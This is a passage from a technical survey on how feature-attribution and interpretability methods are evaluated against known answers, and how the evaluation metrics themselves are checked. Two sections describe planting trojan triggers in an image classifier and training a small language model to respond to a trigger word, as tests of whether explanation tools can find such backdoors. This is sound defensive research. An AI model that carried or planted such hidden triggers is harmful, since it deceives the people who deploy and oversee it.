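where $e$ is the original explanation, $\hat e$ is the explanation of the random network, and $\xi$ measures how widely the attribution values are spread, using the entropy of their histogram. A positive score is good, because a random network should give a more disordered explanation. No method came out best across all the networks and datasets in the study.

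The efficient version avoids the problem with similarity measures but has a new one, because a histogram doesn't record which feature has which value. Suppose the original model outputs $x_2$ and has attributions of (0, 0.5), and randomisation happens to produce a model that outputs $x_1$ and has attributions of (0.5, 0). The explanation has changed as much as it should, but the histogram is the same, so the method scores 0, the same as a method that ignores the model.

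Before blaming a method for failing a randomisation test, a developer should randomise every layer, check that the model's output has changed, and compare the maps with their signs kept. Images with more than one object also help, because a trained network and a random one should rely on different pixels in them. If the map still doesn't change, the method isn't using what the model learned on those images, and the developer can look for the step that discards it. In guided backpropagation the likely cause is the removal of negative signals, because without that step the method is the plain gradient, which passes. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a method, since random numbers would also pass.

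## Planted features and hand-built models as known answers

Comparing an explanation with a correct one, which the randomisation test doesn't do, requires a case with a known answer. A designer can create such a case by planting in the data a feature that any accurate model has to use, or by setting the model's weights by hand.

### Making a model depend on an inserted feature

A planted pattern is a poor test of an explanation if the model can predict accurately without it. One earlier benchmark gave photographs of dogs and birds different backgrounds and counted only the background as the correct explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on those images was accurate when shown only the animal and when shown only the background, so it was unclear which of the two a correct explanation should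 highlight.

Their own design removes the choice by making the original images useless for predicting the label:

1. Relabel each image at random, keeping the old label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, nothing in the original image helps to predict the new label.
2. Insert an artefact, such as a watermark, into the images whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the result. If its accuracy is well above 50%, it must be using the artefact.

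The score is the share of total absolute attribution that falls in the region where the watermark can appear. This region also counts for images without the watermark, because the watermark's absence is a good reason to predict a negative label. Earlier benchmarks often didn't count the region in those images, so they could mark a correct explanation as wrong.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate similar bird species in images altered with blurring, a change of brightness, a shift of hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate, and a correct explanation of these should put nearly all its credit in the altered region. None of the five explanation methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its credit in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, which is the share a random map would get. Methods often detected a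 watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. LIME, for example, can easily cover up a watermark but can't easily draw one where there is none.

With larger values of $r$, the bird itself becomes informative, so the correct split of credit is less obvious. The researchers used Shapley values of accuracy to set a range for it. If $r$ is 0.8 and the network is always right, accuracy is 50% with no information, 100% with the watermark, and at most 80% with only the bird. The watermark then gets at least (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35 of the 0.5 gain in accuracy, or 70% of the credit. The credit SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should. The researchers found no such trend for the other artefacts, even with SHAP.

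They ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labelled the reviews positive or negative at random, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network was more than 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. But its attention weights, which set how much each word counts towards the network's summary of the review, gave the articles only 8.6% of the total, close to their 7.9% share of the words. The network reads the whole review before it assigns these weights, so information about an article may already have spread to the words around it. If so, the network could rely on the articles while giving them little attention, which would make attention a poor explanation of its predictions.

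The 100% target is slightly too strict. Zhou and colleagues accept that a network with 95% accuracy may use other pixels a little, but argue that these can account for at most 5% of its errors. However, accuracy only limits the effect of those pixels on the decision, and they can still change the score. Suppose a network's score starts at −5, gains 10 for a watermark, and changes by between −4 and 4 depending on the bird, with an average change of 0. It never makes a mistake. For an image with a watermark and a bird worth 4, the exact SHAP values are 5 for the watermark and 4 for the bird, so only 56% of the credit is in the region. Training doesn't reward such a large effect from the bird, but a network could keep a smaller one from its random starting weights.

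### Triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a working network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a wrong answer when its input contains a particular trigger. They planted the trojans by training the network for two more rounds on data with a few altered images. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects already in the photographs. A pasted smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

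The team tested 16 feature attribution methods from the widely used Captum library on the pasted pictures, whose positions they knew. They gave the methods images that already contained the trigger, an advantage a real developer wouldn't have. When they measured the correlation between each attribution map and the trigger's position, most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. They also measured the average difference per pixel between the map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. On this measure most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one, a simple method from 2013, almost always did worse than a blank map.

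A blank map is hard to beat on average error because the trigger covers only 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 8%, which gives the blank map an error of only 0.08. A map with a value of 0.8 everywhere on the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else has a higher average error, 0.11, because the faint values cover so many pixels. But its correlation with the mask is 1, and anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. A map that highlights one pixel of the trigger and nothing else beats the blank map and is nearly useless. The comparison with the blank map is therefore weak evidence that the 16 methods are useless, and their failure to beat an edge detector on correlation is more worrying.

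The mask may also be wrong for some triggers. Two of the four pasted pictures each work on only one kind of object. For example, a green star makes the model label a wallet as an orangutan but doesn't change the labels of other objects. A correct explanation of the orangutan prediction should credit the wallet as well as the star.

Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that don't need an image containing the trigger, because they generate or search for images that produce the wrong answer. In surveys of 1,000 people, participants used the tools' output to pick the trigger from eight options. No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and none worked when the trigger was a visual style. The researchers warn that 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions are a narrow basis for judging the tools, and they aren't sure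 failure is strong evidence against a tool. They also note that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

### Masks drawn by people

Many medical benchmarks treat regions marked by experts as the correct explanation. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) argues that comparing explanations with these regions mostly evaluates the model rather than the explanation method. The researchers took a network that detects lung conditions in chest X-rays and trained it further, once so that its Grad-CAM maps would fall inside the radiologists' masks and once so that they would fall outside. The hit rate is the share of maps whose strongest point lies inside the mask.

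| Condition | Version of the network | Accuracy (AUC) | Grad-CAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Trained towards the masks | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Trained away from the masks | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Widened centre of the chest | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Trained towards the masks | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Trained away from the masks | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same explanation method, so a benchmark that used only one version of the network could have given Grad-CAM a good or a terrible score, depending on the version. Lee and colleagues found a smaller effect of the network when they used planted shapes. Three gradient-based methods put about 95% of their credit inside the shape for a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring pixels, but only about 70% for a vision transformer, which can combine information from any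 part of the image.

The X-ray experiment doesn't show that Grad-CAM was right each time, because the extra training rewarded the network for producing certain Grad-CAM maps. The network could have learned to rely on a different part of the X-ray, or to rely on the same part while producing a misleading map, and the scores don't distinguish these cases. Baniecki and colleagues respond by grading the network and the explanation method as a pair, and they treat a large gap between the best and worst cases as a safety problem. This helps someone who has to approve a whole diagnostic system, but not a developer who wants to know whether to fix the network or the explanation method.

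### A feature that helps the model but says nothing about the outcome

Even if we know exactly what a model does, people can still disagree about the correct explanation. Suppose the outcome is $z$, which is 1 or −1. Feature $x_1$ is the outcome plus some noise, and feature $x_2$ is the noise alone. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which removes the noise and recovers the outcome perfectly. Here $x_2$ is called a suppressor. On its own it is unrelated to the outcome, so a model with only $x_2$ would do no better than chance.

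Suppressors occur in ordinary data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to assess whether a reading is high for that patient. In a photograph, a model can use the background to estimate how bright the lighting is.

If the noise is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases. The Shapley values for ($x_1$, $x_2$) are as follows.

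| Outcome | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model output | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) |

In the second case, the marginal values give all the credit to $x_2$. Conditional values also give it credit in two of the four cases, so neither side of the dispute over value functions avoids the problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a similar model with normally distributed noise and found that the plain gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, and SHAP with either value function all credit the suppressor. So do metrics that remove a feature and measure the damage. One of the methods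 that gave it zero takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which in the table is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues count credit to $x_2$ as an error because it can mislead people who use the explanation. A doctor who knows that age doesn't affect the disease may reject a good model because its explanation highlights age. A scientist may mistake the suppressor for a new risk factor. Someone who wants to change the outcome may change $x_2$, which alters the prediction but not the disease. They therefore propose that, at minimum, a method should give a feature credit only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome.

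Researchers who want explanations to describe the model consider the same credit correct. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, define a faithful attribution as one that matches the features that influence the network's output, and $x_2$ clearly influences it. The two middle rows of the table are a good argument for this view. Feature $x_1$ is 0 in both, the outputs are opposite, and only $x_2$ differs. An explanation that gave $x_2$ no credit would have to attribute the difference in output to a feature that hasn't changed. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier study of the problem, acknowledges that the suppressor becomes informative once $x_1$ is known.

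The proposed requirement also has trouble with features that matter only in combination. If the outcome is whether two fair coins match, neither coin is associated with the outcome on its own, so the requirement would forbid crediting either. A rule that tests each feature separately can't distinguish these coins from a suppressor.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, turned the suppressor argument into an image benchmark. Each image is 64 pixels square and contains one or both of two Tetris pieces, a T and an L, on a noisy background. There are four problems:

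- A T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner, added to the background.
- The same pieces, multiplied with the background.
- A T or an L at a random position and rotation.
- Both pieces in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background, where the class depends on whether they match.

The correct explanation is always the pixels of the pieces. The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a model can use the pixels next to a piece, called suppressors, to estimate and subtract the noise on top of the piece.

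The models do seem to use them. In the first problem, a logistic regression was 89.7% accurate with independent noise and 100% accurate with smoothed noise, even though the researchers had made the pieces fainter in the smoothed case.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three kinds of model. Scores varied so much that they declined to name a best method. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases, as they had predicted. With these backgrounds, an edge filter that ignores the model beat nearly all the methods on the third and fourth problems. Two methods designed partly to ignore suppressors did well on the first problem and best on the fourth, but poorly when the pieces moved around.

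Part of the lower score isn't a failure by the model-based standard. If a model subtracts the noise it sees beside a piece, a faithful explanation highlights the pixels beside the piece and gets a lower score on XAI-TRIS. The edge filter's success is better evidence about the images than about the methods, since such a filter finds sharp shapes on smooth backgrounds. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the third problem, because they had to make the pieces very visible for the models to learn it.

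The matching problem also conflicts with the requirement that credited features be associated with the outcome. Each piece is lighter or darker equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues still count the pieces as correct, because their definition also admits features tied to the outcome by construction. That is sensible, but it means the designer's knowledge of the data determines the answer, rather than a statistical rule.

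### Networks with weights set by hand

A network may also ignore some of the features planted in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that ignored the centre would have been correct, but a test that required both would have penalised it. This problem affects tests that reward covering the whole planted region, but not the score that Zhou and colleagues use, which only measures how much credit falls outside that region.

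AttributionLab avoids the gap by setting the network's weights as well as designing the data. Each image contains coloured patches on a dark grey background, and the network has to classify each image by the colour that covers the most pixels. The network is built from small detectors. One outputs 1 if a pixel's red value is exactly 255 and 0 for any other whole number, and others do the same for green and blue. If all three match the target colour, the pixel counts, and later layers add up the pixels of each colour. Every patch pixel therefore matters equally, and the background doesn't matter.

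In this laboratory the researchers could change one setting and see whether an explanation improved:

- Integrated Gradients failed the test with the usual black baseline and passed with the background's dark grey. Occlusion behaved the same way.
- LIME groups pixels into segments before it starts. With one standard segmentation algorithm it failed, and with a newer and better one it passed.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs.

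In the first two results, the method failed because of a setting rather than its main idea. This fix is harder to apply outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the true baseline.

XAI-Units helps more with locating faults, because it has one small hand-built network for each kind of behaviour. In one network, a feature cancels another, as when a patient's normal temperature means little because the patient has just taken a fever drug. In another, a value of zero matters, as with a heart rate of zero. A third has inputs that raise every class's score equally, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows the error of three methods, where lower is better. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, and Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by drawing random orderings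 of the features.

| Behaviour | DeepLIFT, hand-built | DeepLIFT, trained | KernelSHAP, hand-built | KernelSHAP, trained | Shapley sampling, hand-built | Shapley sampling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Inputs with no effect | 62.9 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.355 | 0.187 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

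Lee and colleagues investigated DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 and found a fault in Captum's implementation. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and then applying a normalisation step. Captum's version applied this step only to the probabilities. When Lee and colleagues switched to the class scores, the error fell to 0.99, and when they added the missing step, it fell to 0.

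Lee and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its linear model's inability to capture non-linear behaviour. Sampling too few feature sets is a more likely cause, because the linear model gives the exact Shapley values if KernelSHAP includes every feature set, however non-linear the network is. The cancellation test has 20 features and therefore over a million feature sets. Shapley sampling, which estimates the same kind of quantity, had about an eighth of KernelSHAP's error on that test.

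The cancellation test also conflicts with XAI-TRIS on a closely related question. Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a method gives zero to a feature that cancels another, while Haufe and colleagues want a method to give zero to a suppressor, which also helps the model by cancelling something. A method that did well on both benchmarks would need information about how the features relate to the outcome.

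### Known mechanisms inside language models

Lee and colleagues trained the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. A correct attribution puts its credit on that word. The method that removes one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000 on a version trained to respond very reliably, but 0.078 on the ordinary version. The five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, though it would be hard to call any of them accurate on the ordinary one.

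This test still concerns inputs. To test claims about which parts of a network carry out a computation, researchers need networks whose internal workings are known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make them. The first compiles a simple program into a network's weights, so the network runs exactly that program. The second, interchange intervention training, trains an ordinary network to follow a chosen sequence of steps.

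Suppose a researcher wants a network to add three numbers by summing the first two, then adding the third. The researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copies the part that should hold the first sum from the second run into the first. If the network works as planned, that part now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output changes from 6 to 12. The researcher trains the network to give the right output after such swaps. A method for finding where the network stores the first sum can then be checked against a known answer.

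*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that look for mechanisms inside language models. It tests how well they find the components that carry out a task and the places where a model holds an intermediate value, like the sum above. The right answer can be disputed here too, because a network may hold the same value in two places, and the two copies are then like two identical features.

### Do the results carry over to real models?

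XAI-Units offers the most direct evidence, since it has hand-built and trained networks for the same behaviour. The DeepLIFT fault produced an error of 62.9 on the hand-built network but only 0.002 on the trained one, so someone using only trained networks would hardly have noticed it. Gradient-based methods also did worse on the hand-built cancellation network than on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so a single zero slope does less harm. But Shapley sampling had low errors on both networks, and KernelSHAP had high errors on both. Comparisons between methods on one kind of network seem to carry over to the other better than the sizes of the errors do.

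Hand-built networks can also be strange in ways that trained ones aren't. In AttributionLab, a colour detector responds fully to one exact value and not at all to the values one step above and below it, so its response peaks sharply at each relevant pixel's value. A method that relies on gradients could do badly there and well on a smoother network. Zhang and colleagues found that the same methods behaved similarly on a standard network trained on photographs, but they could judge those maps only by eye.

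If an explanation method is supposed to work on any model, one model on which it fails is enough to refute that claim, while passing the test proves little. This reasoning is sound, but most users only need to know whether the method works on their own model.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, and it recommends running simulations with realistic data from the field in question. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) plan a step in this direction in *EXACT*, a prototype of a public testing platform, by combining XAI-TRIS with brain scans of healthy adults. They paste three to five artificial lesions into each scan, and the model has to classify the lesions as round or irregular. The scans are real and the positions of the lesions are known,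 but real lesions may not look like the artificial ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest an easier check that any developer can do. Before explaining their own model, developers would train the same kind of network on data with a planted feature that it has to use, such as a watermark, and see whether the explanation method finds it. This tests the method on the same architecture and nearly the same data as their own model. If the method misses a watermark that the network certainly uses, the developer has little reason to trust it to find an unknown artefact. Finding the watermark is less informative, because a hospital's real artefacts may be subtler, and in the bird experiments the methods' performance depended strongly on the kind of artefact.

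## Checking the metrics themselves: overlap, disagreement and failure

A benchmark that averages its metrics counts one weakness twice if two of the metrics measure the same thing. Belaid and colleagues removed redundant tests from Compare-xAI manually, which is feasible when the tests are small enough to analyze by hand. Metrics that score explanations of a large network are harder to analyze this way, so researchers usually run them on the same explanations and compare the resulting rankings.

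### Measuring overlap with rank correlations

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose two metrics each rank $n$ explanation methods, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. Then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If lower scores are better on a metric, its ranking has to start from the lowest score.

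XAI-Bench's scores for a small neural network give these ranks on three of its metrics:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | GT-Shapley | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SHAP | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LIME | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| MAPLE | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| breakDown | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Random | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| L2X | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 6 for faithfulness and GT-Shapley, which gives a correlation of 0.89, and to 42 for faithfulness and monotonicity, which gives 0.25.

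Monotonicity's low correlation with the other metrics is weak evidence that it measures something new. Its scores barely differ from the score of random numbers, so its ranking is probably mostly noise, which would correlate poorly with any metric. Faithfulness and GT-Shapley correlate highly because both fill in missing features with values that fit the other features, so when both rank SHAPR above SHAP, that shared choice is counted twice.

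The correlation between two metrics also depends on which methods are included. Suppose the metrics rank four methods 1-2-3-4 and 2-4-1-3, for a correlation of 0. If we add three worthless methods that both metrics put last in the same order, the correlation rises to 0.82, although the metrics still disagree about the original four. Including several variants of one method can also raise the correlation. Almost any metric would rank KernelSHAP higher with more samples, so two metrics could have a correlation of 1 on versions with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples and still disagree about LIME and Integrated Gradients.

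Noise limits how strongly two metrics can correlate. If each metric's rankings on two separate samples of images correlate at only 0.5, the two metrics would correlate with each other at about 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same thing. It therefore makes sense to check first how well each metric's rankings agree across samples.

### Images as examiners

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked saliency metrics with methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. An exam is reliable if different examiners rank the candidates alike. Similarly, a metric is reliable if it ranks explanation methods alike on different images, with the methods as candidates and the images in place of examiners. A later paper, *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, reuses the analogy.

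The team trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and compared four explanation methods and an edge filter on 10,000 test images. The three metrics were deletion with the most relevant pixels first, deletion with the least relevant first, and the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the change in output from altering that pixel alone.

They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for deleting the most relevant pixels first. Part of that agreement came from the edge filter, which ranked low fairly consistently across images, and without it the value fell to 0.37. When the team replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the value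 fell to 0.13. An average over 10,000 images can still be precise, but it doesn't reliably show which method to trust on a particular image.

The averages also conflicted. Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed the methods' order, and the edge filter ranked among the best. The filter gives low scores to large patches of plain colour, and replacing those patches with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

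For each explanation method, Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics' scores across images. The single-pixel metric and the metric that deletes the most relevant pixels first had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34. Even two versions of the deletion metric, one replacing deleted pixels with average colours and the other with random colours, had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77, so 0.6 would be about as high a correlation as one could hope for between two different metrics.

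Scores from the two deletion orders were positively correlated, with a correlation of up to 0.77 for SHAP. If the team correlated the raw scores, the positive correlation is a bad sign, because a good explanation should cause a large drop in one test and a small drop in the other. It probably arises because some predictions are easy to disrupt whichever pixels one changes, so a correlation across images can reflect how fragile each prediction is. Comparing several methods on the same image avoids this problem. The results cover one network and one dataset, and the team presents them as an illustration of what can go wrong.

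### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

Klein, Lüth and colleagues looked for the same disagreement on a much larger scale in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). Their benchmark, LATEC, runs 17 explanation methods on images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (objects represented as points in space). It uses three datasets and three networks for each type of data, and 20 metrics, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes, and three measure complexity, meaning how concentrated the explanation is.

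The faithfulness metrics often gave conflicting rankings. On images, LRP Attention, a method for transformers, ranked first on three of them and 16th or 17th on three others. Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics' ranks for each method were closer together than random ranks would be. They usually were for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients (which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines), but in only about 27% of cases for four other methods, including Occlusion and DeepLIFT.

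The metrics' agreement about KernelSHAP is weak evidence that they measure the same thing, or that KernelSHAP is a poor method for images. On images, 10 of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked it 11th or lower. But the benchmark gave it only 10 samples per explanation and divided images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which is 196 squares for a typical input. Ten samples are too few to estimate 196 attributions well, and almost any metric would detect such a failure.

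On 3D scans, three faithfulness metrics (faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and a monotonicity measure) rank all 17 methods in exactly the same order. This may not mean the metrics are redundant, because the shared ranking is close to the order in which the results table lists the methods. If we set aside four methods, the other 13 follow the listed order except for one swapped pair of neighbours. That could happen if most methods had tied or invalid scores and the software ranked ties by position, so the raw scores are worth checking before merging the three metrics.

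The complexity metrics are a clearer case of redundancy. On 3D scans, a method's ranks across the three metrics had a standard deviation of about half a place, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 places for the faithfulness metrics and 4 to 5 for random ranks. All three measure how few pixels receive the credit, regardless of where those pixels are. Grad-CAM's single compact blob therefore scores as more complex than scattered dots, though most people would see it the other way.

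Klein and colleagues recommend that users rank the methods on each metric separately and report both the mean and the standard deviation of the ranks. The standard deviation shows when metrics disagree about a method. Expected Gradients, for example, did best overall on faithfulness and robustness but came last on all three complexity metrics for images. However, the mean rank still counts redundant metrics several times.

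### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a different kind of metric, based on the idea that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

The simplest case is a partial dependence plot (PDP), which shows the average prediction when we set one feature to each possible value and leave the others as they are in the data. In the cough-and-fever model, the average output is 20. It is 40 if we give everyone a cough and 0 if we give nobody one, so relative to the average, the cough's curve is +20 with a cough and −20 without. The fever's curve has the same values. To rebuild a prediction, we add the cough and fever values to 20.

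| Patient | Model's output | Rebuilt prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 80 | 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 |
| One symptom | 0 | 20 + 20 − 20 = 20 |
| Neither | 0 | 20 − 20 − 20 = −20 |

The score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's output that the rebuilt predictions reproduce. Every prediction here is off by 20, so the average squared error is 400. The variance is 1,200, so $R^2$ is 1 − 400/1,200, or 0.67. The missing third comes from the interaction between the symptoms, which no sum of separate curves can represent. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive reconstruction.

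SHAP and LIME return numbers for single inputs. To get a curve for a feature, the researchers sort the inputs into 20 bins by the feature's value and average its attributions in each bin. For LIME, they first turn the slopes into contributions, using each feature's distance from its average.

The researchers tested PDP, SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects (ALE), a variant of PDP that avoids unrealistic combinations of features, on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic ones, using four kinds of model. These are the average scores on new inputs from the real datasets, before and after a regression rescaled each curve.

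| Method | $R^2$ | $R^2$ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Whether SHAP or PDP does better depends on whether the features are independent. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are dependent. It did slightly worse on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. The cough-and-fever model shows why SHAP had no advantage on those five. Averaged over patients, the SHAP value is +20 for people with a cough and −20 for people without one. PDP gives the same curve, so the two methods differ only by estimation error.

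Most of SHAP's lead on the real data comes from scale, since rescaling shrinks it from 0.096 to 0.018. SHAP values must add up to the difference between each prediction and the average prediction, which suits a test that adds them up. PDP's curves can have the wrong scale when features are strongly correlated, because the method queries the model on combinations of feature values that rarely occur. At a correlation of 0.85, rescaling improved PDP's score by 59% for a neural network but by only 4% for a random forest, whose predictions can't go far beyond the values it learned.

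The metric also can't show which of two identical features a model uses. If the model outputs $x_2$ and $x_1$ is an exact copy, the attributions (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0) all rebuild the predictions perfectly. The metric therefore favors neither value function in the Shapley dispute, but it also gives a perfect score to (0.5, 0), which is wrong under both.

Selbæk and Hammer tested whether the new metric repeats older ones by correlating it with five established metrics in two ways. The first correlation pools every dataset, model, method and data split. The second ranks only the four explanation methods for the same model and data, then averages over 1,040 such comparisons.

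| Established metric | Pooled correlation | Same model and data |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.237 | 0.035 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 0.003 |

Max-sensitivity measures how far an explanation moves when the input changes slightly, and sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated the explanation is. Infidelity looks almost unrelated to the new metric in the pooled figures but not in the matched ones, because its values depend on the scale of each model's output and so can't be compared across models. Users want to know whether two metrics would pick the same method, and the matched figures show this. But with only four methods, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a single comparison means little and any conclusion has to rest on the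 average.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their metric is a faithfulness metric. They add that the low correlations could come from different scoring formulas or from testing a rebuilt model on new data, and that their design doesn't separate these two causes.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

A correlation doesn't show which of two disagreeing metrics is right. Selbæk and Hammer therefore made explanations worse by known amounts and checked whether each metric scored the intact version higher. They added random noise to each curve, setting the noise level as a multiple of the curve's spread. In the harshest version they shuffled each curve's values, so the effect sizes stayed the same but were paired with the wrong feature values. The table shows how often each metric ranked the intact explanation first, where 0.5 is chance.

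| Metric | Noise × 0.5 | Noise × 1 | Noise × 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilding the model | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged explanation a better score. Noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which concentrates the credit on them. If two features should each get 2 points and noise changes the scores to 3.5 and 0.5, the explanation is worse but more concentrated. The two metrics fail for the same reason, so they are redundant here, as they were in LATEC. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but a benchmark that averages them with faithfulness metrics favors explanations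 damaged in this way.

Infidelity detected noise but usually scored the shuffled explanation higher than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because infidelity mostly tests the size of the attributions. A mismatch of units could cause this, since infidelity treats attributions as slopes and these are contributions. Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk per year of age, the average age is 40, and two patients are aged 45 and 35. Their contributions for age are +10 and −10. If we use these as slopes, the predicted drops in output from making each patient a year younger are 10 and −10, but the actual drop is 2 for both. The squared errors are 64 and 144. If we swap the two contributions, the errors become 144 and 64, so the average is the same. Infidelity therefore can't detect the swap, but it does penalise noise, because noise makes the numbers larger. If the researchers didn't convert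 the contributions to slopes first, the failure is at least partly due to the mismatch of units.

Max-sensitivity did well because noise and shuffling make a smooth curve jagged, so the explanation jumps when the input changes slightly. This has little to do with faithfulness, since an explanation that gives every feature zero never jumps and would get a perfect score. Max-sensitivity would probably also miss an error such as swapping the curves for age and income, because both would stay smooth. The researchers point out that their test damages curves, that three of the six metrics use attributions derived from those curves, and that damaging the attributions before turning them into curves might order the metrics differently. Damaging explanations in several ways would make the comparison more convincing and take little extra work, since the correct order is known in advance.

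### Rankings that change with the model and the settings

In another 2026 study, Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 explanation methods on eight image networks and found no evidence that they differed (p = 0.57) on faithfulness correlation, the best metric in the damage test. This metric removes random sets of features and correlates the change in output with the attributions of the removed features. The damage test used 50 sets, each covering 30% of the features, while the image study used 20 sets, each covering 224 of 50,176 pixels (about 0.4%).

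Removing so few pixels probably barely changes the output. The scores for single images had a typical standard deviation of 0.23, which is what we'd expect from correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. Nishankar and colleagues used the default set size of a popular software package and limit their conclusion to these settings. If a metric can't separate any methods, it makes sense to try removing more of the input before giving up on the metric.

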